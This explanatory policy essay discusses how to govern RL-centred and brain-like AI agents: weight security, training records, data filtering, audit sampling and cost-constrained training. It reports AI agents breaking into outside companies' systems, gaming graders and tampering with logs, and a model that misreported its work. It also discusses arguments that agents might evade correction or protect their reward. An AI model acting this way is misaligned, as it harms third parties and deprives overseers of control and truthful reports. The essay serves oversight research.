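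Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, considered the same rules in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But they said national security can outweigh this protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would directly reduce it. They struck nothing down and sent the case back to be reconsidered under the amended rules.

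So neither appeal left standing a ruling that the government can't restrict a dangerous algorithm. A narrower law, with clear criteria, deadlines and a right to go to court, would avoid the faults the Ninth Circuit panel found. The government would still have to convince a judge that the danger was real, which would be difficult for a toy program that did nothing impressive. Even at their strictest, the encryption rules ended up excluding the academic paper and most printed code. If a brain-like algorithm fits in a paper, a government that copied those rules would fail to control it. Byrnes has overstated what the courts did, but his practical conclusion looks right.

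### What secrecy could still achieve

A published algorithm doesn't include everything someone needs to use it. Papers tend to leave out the failed experiments, the exact settings and the small fixes that made a method work. DeepSeek, a strong team, still needed months to reproduce o1. A brain-like algorithm might be harder to reproduce, because fewer engineers would have experience with anything similar.

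An estimate by Byrnes gives some idea of how long this know-how could delay a competitor. He thinks that once the new design does something clearly impressive, it would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field. George hopes to have 30 researchers at Astera this year, and a team that size could do 30 person-years of research in one year. Byrnes also expects researchers who get stuck to find the missing tricks in the 100,000 or so papers on how the brain works. Those papers haven't yet led anyone to the algorithm, but they may be much more useful to people who already know roughly what to look for.

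A group that wanted time for testing could benefit from even a short delay. If it were well ahead and nobody else knew its method, it could train a slightly more capable system, study it and fix what went wrong before continuing. If the method were public, every pause would let competitors catch up. Byrnes agrees that a deliberate slowdown would need excellent secrecy and a large lead, and he expects it to gain months at best.

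Secrecy also hampers safety work, because outside researchers can't look for flaws in a system they don't know about, and nobody can check whether the leading group is using its extra time for tests or to get further ahead. Open publication makes the most sense early on, when the systems are weak and outsiders can study them safely, and is most dangerous just as the algorithm begins to work. If Byrnes is right that the design will look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superhuman, a laboratory that plans to publish at first and stop later might publish the crucial step without recognising it. It would do better to decide in advance which results to withhold, such as any method that learns a wide range of tasks with a hundredth of the usual data.

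### Copies that keep learning

RAND wrote its recommendations for very large models that customers use over the internet. A central recommendation is to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems. This is practical when every copy is identical, because the developer can store one master file and delete any copy it doesn't need.

If an agent keeps learning during use, each customer's copy gradually diverges from the others. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have their own copy, and each copy has a 0.1 per cent annual chance of theft. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A thief who wants the agent's general abilities can steal any copy, so those abilities are only as secure as the least protected copy. The risk is highest when customers run the agent on their own machines, and much lower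 if the copies stay in the developer's data centres, where the same guards and software can protect all of them.

A copy that learns at work also learns private information. An agent in a hospital would know about patients, and one in a factory would know how the company makes its products. This information might be spread across the weights, where it would be hard to find or delete. Its presence changes the result of the steal-or-reproduce test for brain-like designs. Anyone with the algorithm could cheaply train another general intelligence, but they could not recover a particular hospital's records that way. Guarding the weights would then do little to limit the spread of the technology, but it would still protect the people and companies the system had worked for.

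Developers may want the copies to share what they learn, because this would improve all of them at once. But updates to the weights would then travel constantly between sites, and someone could intercept them on the way. One company's secrets could also end up in a copy that works for its competitor. A strict limit on outgoing data would slow the sharing.

Newer models will soon surpass a stolen language model whose weights are fixed, but a stolen agent that learns continually can improve as the thief uses it. The theft of an early, fairly weak version could therefore become a serious problem later.

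Developers could avoid some of this by building agents that adapt only through feedback held in their working context. Such an agent could use one fixed set of weights in a guarded data centre and keep a separate, encrypted memory for each customer. That would leave a single valuable file to protect, and the developer could delete a customer's memory on request. But such an agent might learn less deeply than one that changed its weights, so companies would have a commercial reason to choose the less secure design.

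### Controls that transfer

RAND's measures for controlling people and networks are the most useful for other designs. At SL3, a company reduces the number of people with access, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and monitors its staff for unusual behaviour. It can apply the same rules to a simulator, a reward function or the code for a learning algorithm. It can also divide the work so that few employees know the whole method, though researchers usually make faster progress when they can discuss everything.

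RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights, and some wanted no more than a few dozen. A large AI company would struggle to meet that limit, but a laboratory with 30 researchers would already roughly meet it. The small laboratory would probably lack the money and expertise for RAND's higher security levels, which need dedicated security teams with experience of state hackers.

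Restricted network access also transfers well, and may be easier for an experimental brain-like system than for a commercial language model. A company that sells a chatbot has to keep it online, whereas a laboratory training an unreleased system on ten chips can disconnect them from the internet with almost no disruption. This would also make it harder for the system to copy itself elsewhere. Restricting access is more difficult for an agent that learns by acting in the real world, because it needs a connection to learn. Its developer could still restrict the agent to a short list of approved machines and services, log everything it sends, and keep the learning code on a separate network that the agent can't reach.

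## What replaces data provenance when an agent makes its own data?

A company that trains a language model can, in principle, list the books, websites and data sets used to train it. An agent that learns by playing against itself has no such sources, and a list of the sources behind a simulator would explain little about what the agent learned in it. How much this matters depends on why people want the list.

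### Four reasons to keep records

One reason to track where training data came from is copyright and consent. Authors want to know whether a company copied their work, and people whose messages or medical details ended up in a data set may want that information removed.

Records also help developers detect tampering. Someone could plant false documents on websites a developer is likely to scrape, so that the model learns something untrue or reacts in a hidden way to a particular phrase. If the developer recorded each document's source and a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes whenever the file changes), engineers can find the planted documents and train without them.

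Engineers may also want to explain a model's behaviour by tracing it to something in the data. Finally, a developer that knows what its data contains can remove dangerous material, such as papers on making viruses spread more easily, before training.

### The European summary

Since August 2025, anyone who places a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must name the large public data sets they used and the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, ranked by volume of material. Small companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For data licensed from rights holders, providers only have to disclose that they used some and whether it was text, images or something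 else. They must also describe data from users, material generated by AI models, and any other sources. They don't have to reveal the exact mix, which the Commission treats as a trade secret.

The form is mainly useful for copyright and privacy claims. It would rarely help anyone find a planted document, because it doesn't list individual works.

The provider of a general agent trained entirely by self-play could answer "no" to most of the form's questions. The section on synthetic data covers training on the outputs of "another AI model", which arguably excludes an agent's own games. The provider would probably describe those games in a few sentences under "other sources". The form has no section for reward functions or training environments, so two agents with opposite rewards could have identical summaries.

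### Copyright, consent and tampering

An RL-centred agent raises fewer copyright questions than a language model, but its simulator may contain other people's artwork, maps or software. A company that trains agents on commercial video games may also need the owners' permission. Consent matters more if the agent learns in the real world. Silver and Sutton's health assistant would learn from its users' heart rates and sleep, so the law would need to protect users more than authors.

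A brain-like system that learned partly from books would raise both kinds of question, but it might not need many books. If it learned as efficiently as Flapping Airplanes thinks people do, 15 million to 150 million tokens would be enough. That is roughly 150 to 1,500 books, which a developer could afford to license.

For both designs, preventing tampering becomes largely a matter of software security. A planted document is a tiny part of a language model's data, whereas a changed line in the reward function affects every later episode (one attempt at a task from start to finish). But reward code is short, so a developer can fingerprint it and review each change, which is much easier than checking trillions of tokens. These checks don't help when an agent learns in the world, because a customer or competitor could deliberately give it misleading experiences, which a fingerprint can't distinguish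 from honest ones.

### Withholding dangerous knowledge

Filtering training data works well on small language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For their strictest filter, they used another model to compile keywords from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then removed every training document containing at least two of the keywords, about 8 per cent of the pretraining set. On one version of a test of knowledge about biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same.

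The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of the withheld kind of text. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could train for longer, and think finding good enough text would be the main obstacle. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge and tested it mostly with multiple-choice questions, so the results may not apply to the planning of a real attack.

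There is some evidence that filtering works better as models grow. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The effect was weaker in smaller models. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) trained models to get worse at medical text during pretraining. At a billion weights, undoing this took over 20 times as much additional text as undoing filtering alone. These are all small models, but the results are evidence against the idea that a bigger model will automatically learn what a filter was meant to remove.

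Filtering may weaken under other designs because a capable learner could look up what its developer withheld, or work it out. There is good evidence that it could use what it looked up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it successfully, and an agent with internet access could find such passages. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool, so the model would add little. That is a fair reply for a model that only repeats what it finds, but less so for an agent that can combine fifty papers and plan the laboratory work.

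The idea that an agent could rediscover knowledge withheld from it is mostly conjecture. AlphaZero found the standard chess openings unaided, but it had the exact rules and could play as many games as it needed. Nobody can test a virus that easily. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) offers a theory of how a language model might reach facts missing from its data, by guessing within a narrow range of plausible conjectures. On this theory, some of those conjectures are false, so the guesses have to be tested. An RL-centred agent can test its guesses wherever its simulator is accurate. Its developer could therefore withhold knowledge by leaving the relevant biology out of the simulator and blocking access to real laboratories. This should work for an agent that runs warehouses, but a company that wants an agent to design medicines will need to include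 the biology.

Filtering might achieve very little for a brain-like system. O'Brien and colleagues could not undo their filtering with the 300 million tokens they tried. If a language model needed ten times as many, a system that needed 100,000 times less data would need only 30,000 tokens, about the length of a few scientific papers, and could easily come across that much after release. This is only an illustration, because the ratio is a start-up's estimate for human learning as a whole and may not apply to a single subject. But no experiment on a fast, continual learner justifies relying on a filter.

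### What shaped the agent

A list of data sources is least useful for explaining the behaviour of an agent that generates its own data. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) points out that such data depends on the system's decisions and on how its surroundings respond. To understand an agent's experience, engineers have to know what the environment allowed and what it rewarded.

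They also need to know how the graders (the tests, models or people that decided the score) worked. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined training data for an open coding agent. Each example was included because its program had passed a set of tests. Rajan ran 873 of these programs beside the correct solutions, and an AI reviewer judged that 6.9 per cent were wrong despite passing. One program detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table it had prepared. A summary listing "open-source code and model outputs" would be accurate but would reveal none of this. No person checked the reviewer's verdicts, though reviews by other models gave broadly similar rates.

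The order of tasks matters too, because what an agent has already learned affects what it does next and therefore what it can learn from. Suppose a warehouse robot trains first on tasks that reward speed and only later on tasks that penalise breakages. By then it may handle boxes so quickly that it rarely tries handling them carefully, and so has little chance to learn that doing so avoids penalties. A robot trained on the same tasks in the opposite order might behave differently.

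Even complete records won't always explain a model's behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic found that one model had repeatedly dismissed evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic searched the training data for the origin of this biased reasoning and found no single cause, though it had far better access to the records than any regulator would have.

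### When Anthropic paused its environments

Anthropic had already started to treat training environments as needing approval. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. During that time it wrote a common specification for rewards and environments and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before use. It found problems in over 10 per cent of the environments, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

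After the break-ins came to light in July, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. It used the time to build a classifier that detects and blocks escape attempts as they happen. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused until a person could review them or the classifier improved.

This is a useful precedent because Anthropic could suspend the riskiest environments while other work continued. A regulator could take a similar approach to an RL-centred company, requiring approval for an environment that gives an agent internet access but not for one that teaches it to stack boxes. Anthropic also had good reason to focus on environments, since a model it deliberately trained on 80 exploitable ones would then attack simulated outside systems to get a better score.

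However, approval depends on the reviewers' judgment. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use. The public also has to rely on the company's own account for most of this. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) based its report of the pause on the company's post, and no law required Anthropic to pause or to disclose the pause.

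### A record of environments and rewards

The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed are a model for a fuller record. Each report would describe what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective and what evidence would show they were wrong. Developers would update it as the system changed. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) suggested using these reports alongside the existing documents for data sets and models.

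For an advanced RL-centred agent, a full record might look like this.

| Item | What to keep | What it could help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Code for each version, dates of use, share of training | Skills, and tricks that work in only one simulator |
| Reward function | Code, every change, who approved it and why | A sudden change in what the agent pursues |
| Graders | Versions, instructions, measured error rates | Wrong answers that earned a reward |
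| Order of tasks | The schedule, or the program that chose each task | Habits from early training |
| Tools and network | What the agent could reach and what it did reach | Outside information, effects on real systems |
| Logs | Episodes with their scores, and a fingerprint of the full set | Faults that nobody expected |
| Saved weights | Copies at regular intervals | When a behaviour began |

Developers of hybrid models already produce much of this information. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on models that work from the command line, describes preparing environments so that answers don't leak, blocking some actions during training and auditing the results. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using an agent to search each environment for ways to cheat before training begins.

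Saved weights let a developer go back and correct problems it finds during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was addressing comments to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company changed the training environments and resumed from a copy saved three days earlier. Without that copy or a record of recent changes, it would have had to restart from a much earlier point or leave the behaviour in place.

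Publishing the whole record would be a mistake, because the simulator and reward function may be worth stealing. A developer could give the full record to an auditor in confidence and publish a summary listing the types of environment, the general purpose of the rewards and the share of environments that failed review.

Practice inside an agent's own world model may be especially hard to record. World models are internal simulations that an agent uses to predict the results of its actions, and The Decoder describes them as central to David Silver's plans. If an agent practises inside its world model, some of its experience never happens in any environment its developer built. The developer would also have to save versions of the world model and a sample of what the agent imagined.

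### Checking a billion episodes

Suppose an RL-centred agent trains for one billion episodes. At 100 kilobytes each, the logs would take up 100 terabytes, which is easy to store. But if a person needed five minutes to read each episode, reading them all would take 83 million hours, or more than 40,000 years of full-time work, so human auditors have to sample.

If a fault appears in a fraction f of episodes and an auditor picks n episodes at random, the chance of including at least one faulty episode is

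P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Episodes sampled | Fault in 1 in 1,000 | Fault in 1 in 100,000 | Fault in 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.99% | 10% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs in a fraction f of episodes, an auditor needs to sample about 3/f episodes. A fault in 1 in 100,000 episodes therefore needs a sample of 300,000, even though it occurs 10,000 times in a full run of a billion episodes. A fault in 1 in 10 million needs a sample of 30 million. It would occur only 100 times in the full run, but could still be serious if each occurrence was an attempt to break into a real computer.

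These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half, a 63 per cent chance falls to 39 per cent. Faults can be hard to recognise. When Rajan asked one AI model to find programs that would wrongly pass the tests, it succeeded on 22 per cent of 49 tasks, while a newer model succeeded on 58 per cent, so an auditor using the older model would have cleared many faulty tests.

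Good records make an auditor much more likely to find a fault with a sample of the same size. Suppose the run used 1,000 environments, and the grader wrongly rewarded half of the 10,000 episodes in one small environment. That is 5,000 faulty episodes in a billion, and a random sample of 100,000 has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one. If the auditor instead takes 100 episodes from each environment, the sample is still 100,000 episodes but is virtually certain to include a faulty one. The auditor can do this only if the record shows which environment each episode came from.

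Auditors can also look where cheating is most likely. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training across 147 environments, describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. The developers searched for attempts to read the grader's files, checked for large groups of identical scores and reconstructed the agent's actions in the three best sessions from each environment.

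Computers can search every episode for signs that someone has thought of in advance. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents, then later found a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It also scanned about 481 million transcripts for web addresses and other signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found nothing new of similar severity. A billion-episode run is about twice the size of that scan, so a complete automated search is realistic. But a search for web addresses won't find an agent that has learned to flatter its grader, so auditors would still need random samples to find faults nobody had thought of. They should choose the samples themselves, after the developer has handed over a fingerprint of the full logs, so that the developer can't quietly remove the worst episodes.

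### An upbringing instead of a data set

For a brain-like system, the closest thing to a data set would be its upbringing. A record of it would include the learning algorithm, the built-in rewards and the developmental setting, including where the system learned, who taught it, what it read and in what order. The code might be short, but it wouldn't explain the result by itself, because two systems with identical code could turn out differently if one learned from patient teachers and the other from people who tried to trick it.

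The upbringing may be short enough to record in full. Twenty years of experience at 16 waking hours a day is about 117,000 hours. One person would need 58 years of full-time work to watch it all, but a team could do it, and software could search it easily. If the system grew up in a simulator, auditors could also rerun the upbringing with one thing changed, such as a teacher or a reward, and see whether the worrying behaviour still appeared. They couldn't do that with a real-world upbringing. None of this would help with a small laboratory that kept no records, and if training is as cheap as Byrnes thinks, there could be thousands of those.

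The record would also have to continue after release. The European Commission doesn't require providers' training-data summaries to cover material that a model meets during use, unless the model "actively learns" from it. A brain-like system would learn this way, so its provider would have to disclose that material and update the summary every six months, which is a long interval for a system that learns quickly, or sooner after a major change. The summary's section on user data also leaves out customer data used to adapt a model for a specific purpose, which might cover much of what a hospital's own copy of the system learned at work.

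A detailed log of that copy's experience would help engineers explain a harmful decision, but it would also be a second set of the hospital's patient records. The hospital could keep the log on its own computers and send the developer only a digital fingerprint of it, which an investigator could later use to check that nobody had altered the log. If a patient asked the hospital to erase her data, deleting her log entries would not remove what the weights had absorbed. Restoring a copy saved before she arrived would remove that, but also everything the system had since learned from other patients.

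## Can refusal be trained into an agent that did not start from human text?

Developers of language models rely heavily on refusal training to prevent harmful decisions. This training depends on the model having already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may not work on an agent that did not start from human text.

### How a language model learns to refuse

Developers usually start by pairing harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. A language model then trains on these pairs by predicting the next token, as it did in pretraining. The examples cover only a tiny fraction of possible harmful requests, but the model can extend them to new cases because pretraining has already taught it that a question about nerve gas resembles a question about pipe bombs.

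Next comes preference training. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the usual practice as learning a single reward model from many people's combined feedback, and warns that this can suppress minority preferences. In the standard formula, if two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that people prefer the first is

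P = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A refusal that scores two points more than a compliant answer should therefore win 88 per cent of comparisons.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The ideal result multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose β is 1, the pretrained model refuses a particular request 5 per cent of the time, and refusing scores five points more than complying. Training multiplies the odds of a refusal by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the refusal rate to 89 per cent.

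The same calculation gives a very different result for a network with random weights. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes makes up a figure of 10⁻⁵⁰ for the chance that such a network would produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem. If a coherent refusal were equally unlikely, the training above would raise its chance to about 10⁻⁴⁸, and nobody would ever see one. This kind of training, which Byrnes calls "a gentle thumb on the scale", can only make a behaviour more common if the model already produces it sometimes. Developers can't solve this by removing the penalty, because a model optimised too hard for the score exploits the reward model's mistakes and may print the word "bean" over and over.

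Many developers also write a policy that sets out what the model should and shouldn't do. During training, the model reasons about how the policy applies to a request before it answers, and another model may grade the answer against the same policy. A rule against giving serious help to someone planning an attack is useful only if the model has already learned what counts as serious help and as an attack, which it does in pretraining.

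Finally, developers run separate classifiers that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. A classifier can stop a harmful answer even when the main model fails to refuse the request. But the classifier is often a language model too, and it can only check input it can read.

An RL-centred agent without language would lack everything these methods build on. Its developer could give it a "decline" action and reward it for choosing that action on harmful tasks. The agent would probably learn to decline tasks that resembled the ones in training. But poisoning a reservoir and sabotaging a railway signal would produce sensor data that look nothing alike, and only someone who knows how both would harm people would put them in the same category. The developer would have to build training tasks for each kind of harm, and would inevitably miss some.

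Putting a language model in front of the agent to read each request and pass on only the acceptable ones would be easier than training the agent to refuse. This would work against misuse as long as requests arrived in words and the owner left the screening in place. It would not affect how the agent carried out the requests that got through.

### Harm that nobody requested

Refusal training protects against misuse, in which a person asks for help with something harmful. But an agent can also do harm while working on an innocent task, because the harmful action brings it closer to a reward, and in that case there is no harmful request to refuse. The best evidence of this comes from OpenAI's hybrid models in 2026, which had learned from human text, so it applies only by analogy to designs that did not.

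In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

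The Decoder reports that OpenAI initially described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test answers, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

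If METR is right, the agents broke into another company's systems without being asked, to get a better score. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to deceive people, although it had already helped with the break-in. So some of the restraint these models had learned carried over, but not enough to stop the group. About 500 agents on the message board did not join the attack, but that doesn't mean they refused to.

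The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has looked for similar behaviour in simulations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A model could refuse every harmful request in conversation and still do badly on this test.

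OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It shelved the release in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles and still respect its limits.

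An RL-centred developer would face the same difficulty with less help. A model trained on human text has learned, at least roughly, what people mean by a task and what they would object to. An agent that learned only from rewards would treat a locked door and a heavy door as the same kind of obstacle unless its training had given it a reason to distinguish them.

Byrnes gave a possible explanation for this pattern a year before these incidents. He argued that a pretrained model mostly behaves as people would in similar circumstances, and that heavy RL on tasks with checkable answers then selects for success by any available means. He expected deception to increase as RL contributed more of a model's ability. The 2026 evidence fits his prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies trained their models in faulty environments that rewarded cheating. Anthropic found many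 such environments when it reviewed its own. OpenAI is still investigating what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is too early to say which explanation matters more.

### Putting a limit on harm

Constrained reinforcement learning is the closest equivalent to refusal for an agent without language. The developer writes a second function, the cost, that measures harm in the same way that the reward measures success. If R is the agent's total reward, C its total cost and d the highest acceptable cost, the aim of training is to

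maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E means the expected, or average, value.

Suppose an agent directs a fleet of delivery robots and can choose among three plans. The fast plan uses back streets, where people report only a quarter of the collisions. The steady plan keeps to main roads, where cameras record every one.

| Plan, if used every day | Reward a year | Actual collisions a year | Recorded collisions a year |
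|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Steady | 80 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without a limit, the agent uses the fast plan. If the developer measures collisions accurately and sets a limit of 3 a year, the agent can't use the fast plan every day, and the steady plan becomes the best single choice. The agent can do a little better by using the fast plan on a quarter of days and the steady plan on the rest, which causes exactly 3 collisions a year and earns 85 points. Algorithms often find such a solution by subtracting a penalty for each collision and raising it until the average number of collisions falls to the limit. Here the penalty settles at 5 points per collision, and both plans score 70 points after penalties.

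Now suppose the cost function counts only recorded collisions. The fast plan appears to cause 1.5 a year, well below the limit, so the agent uses it every day and causes 6, as it would without the limit. Tightening the limit to 1.6 would not help, because the agent could no longer use the steady plan every day but could still use the fast one.

Even when the cost is accurate, a limit on its average leaves room for rare disasters, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people adds only 0.001 expected deaths. For harms on that scale, a developer would do better to block the dangerous actions altogether. An agent that learns by trial and error may also have to cause some collisions before it learns to avoid them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street.

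The hardest part is writing the cost function, because deception and undue pressure are harder to define than collisions. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are identical in practice, though only the first sounds sensible, because a program can penalise only the lies it detects. An agent trained this way could become honest or learn to lie without being detected.

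Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, compares the general problem to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks how similar two goals must be for an agent to safely pursue one instead of the other. In the delivery example, the recorded and actual figures agree on two of the three plans, but the agent chooses the third.

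Human text could still help indirectly. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Seno and colleagues, 2025) notes that desired behaviour is difficult to turn into a reward, even for a racing game. The researchers used pretrained models to search for suitable reward functions based on written instructions, and the resulting agents raced as intended. A developer could similarly use a language model to write or apply a cost function for an agent that was not trained on human text. The agent would then benefit somewhat from human ideas about harm. But it would also have an incentive to find cases the language model misjudged, and a more capable agent would find more of them.

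### Would a brain-like system care about people?

A brain-like system might read enough to understand very well what harms people, but Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that this would not make it care. Someone who watches a stranger queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. Similarly, a system could learn from novels that people hate being betrayed and use that knowledge to betray them more effectively.

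He argues that language models are different because of how pretraining works. A model that learns that a kind reply usually follows a certain message also becomes more likely to write that reply. In a brain, predicting what someone else will do is separate from deciding what to do. People imitate one another only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because a friend does it, or avoid it because an enemy does. On this account, a brain-like system's motives would come from its built-in rewards, and it would have no imitated kindness for refusal training to select from.

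Silver and Sutton think their adjustable reward function could keep such motives under control. A second learning process would keep tuning it to the user's satisfaction. If an agent with the goal of making paperclips began to alarm people, that process would change the goal before the agent used up the world's resources. They compare this to people setting goals for one another and revising those goals when somebody exploits a loophole. They also expect the slow pace of real-world experiments to act as a natural brake. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that learning from experience will increase some risks.

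Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Adding human feedback to the reward doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could coerce or manipulate people into giving good feedback. Letting a second process choose among a hundred signals doesn't help either if every possible combination rewards something dangerous.

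Developers already deal with problems like these by watching what an agent does, switching it off and correcting the reward. Byrnes accepts that this works now and will for some time. He expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to get around correction as it would any other obstacle, perhaps by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. There might be warning signs, but he thinks developers would train those away and believe they had solved the problem.

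Even a perfect reward function might not be enough. A capable agent chooses its plans using a learned forecast of reward, which can be wrong about situations the agent has never encountered. Byrnes gives the example of a person who never tries an addictive drug for fear of becoming addicted. The drug would be rewarding, but the person has learned to predict that taking it would be bad. An agent might similarly prevent its developer from changing its reward because it would judge the change by its existing goals.

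One reader objected that companies will have to solve these problems anyway, because an agent that cheats is no use to customers. That is a good reason to expect steady progress on cheating that customers notice. It is a weaker reason to expect progress on agents that behave well only when someone is checking, since their customers would be satisfied. Byrnes shows that several particular rewards would go wrong, and he invites people to propose others so that he can find the flaws. This supports his claim that nobody has a reward known to produce concern for people, but it doesn't prove that feedback would always fail. Much depends on whether people will notice an agent's mistakes in time to correct them, and Silver and Sutton give no reason to be sure that they will.

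Limiting an agent to short-term goals might reduce the danger. An agent that cared only about the user's fitness over the next hour would gain little from a scheme to take over a hospital. Some of Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind have studied a similar method, called MONA. However, limiting agents this way would sacrifice long-term planning, which is one of the main attractions of learning from experience.

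Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because humans are an example of one. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people have innate drives that make them care about others and want to fit in. He guesses that the genome builds these drives with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. *Reward Function Design*, a companion essay, treats the drives as proof that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents. He suspects that the drives respond to a person's thoughts as well as their actions. If so, a machine with similar drives could find a lie unpleasant even when nobody would discover it.

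Nobody yet knows what those lines of code are. Byrnes complains that most researchers who build AI from neuroscience study how the brain learns and ignore what it rewards. McCaleb's hope that brain-like systems will be naturally aligned with human thinking depends on copying both the learning and the rewards. If engineers work out the cortex before the reward system, they could end up with a highly capable learner whose motives they have to invent themselves.

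Copying human drives would also bring some human faults. People often care much more about their own group than about strangers, and some behave badly once they have power over others. A machine could also end up caring about the wrong things, for instance by sympathising with other AI systems and feeling nothing for people. Still, a system with the average person's reluctance to hurt others would be much safer than one with none, and copying human drives seems the most promising idea for brain-like designs.

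### What to require in place of refusal rates

A refusal rate is still worth reporting for any system that takes requests in words, because it shows how easily someone could misuse the system. For an agent that acts independently, regulators could also require developers to report how often it takes unauthorised actions on long tasks. The most useful tests would include tasks on which the agent could score better by exceeding its authority. Developers could report results with external safeguards on and off, so that regulators could tell how much the results depended on the agent's own training.

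Where a developer relies on a cost function, regulators could ask for evidence that the cost measures real harm. In the delivery example, an inspector who checked the back streets for a few weeks would find that only a quarter of collisions were recorded. The developer could then correct the count or set the limit to account for the unrecorded collisions. Regulators should also ask for a separate list of actions that the agent must be physically or technically unable to take, since a limit on average cost gives poor protection against catastrophes.

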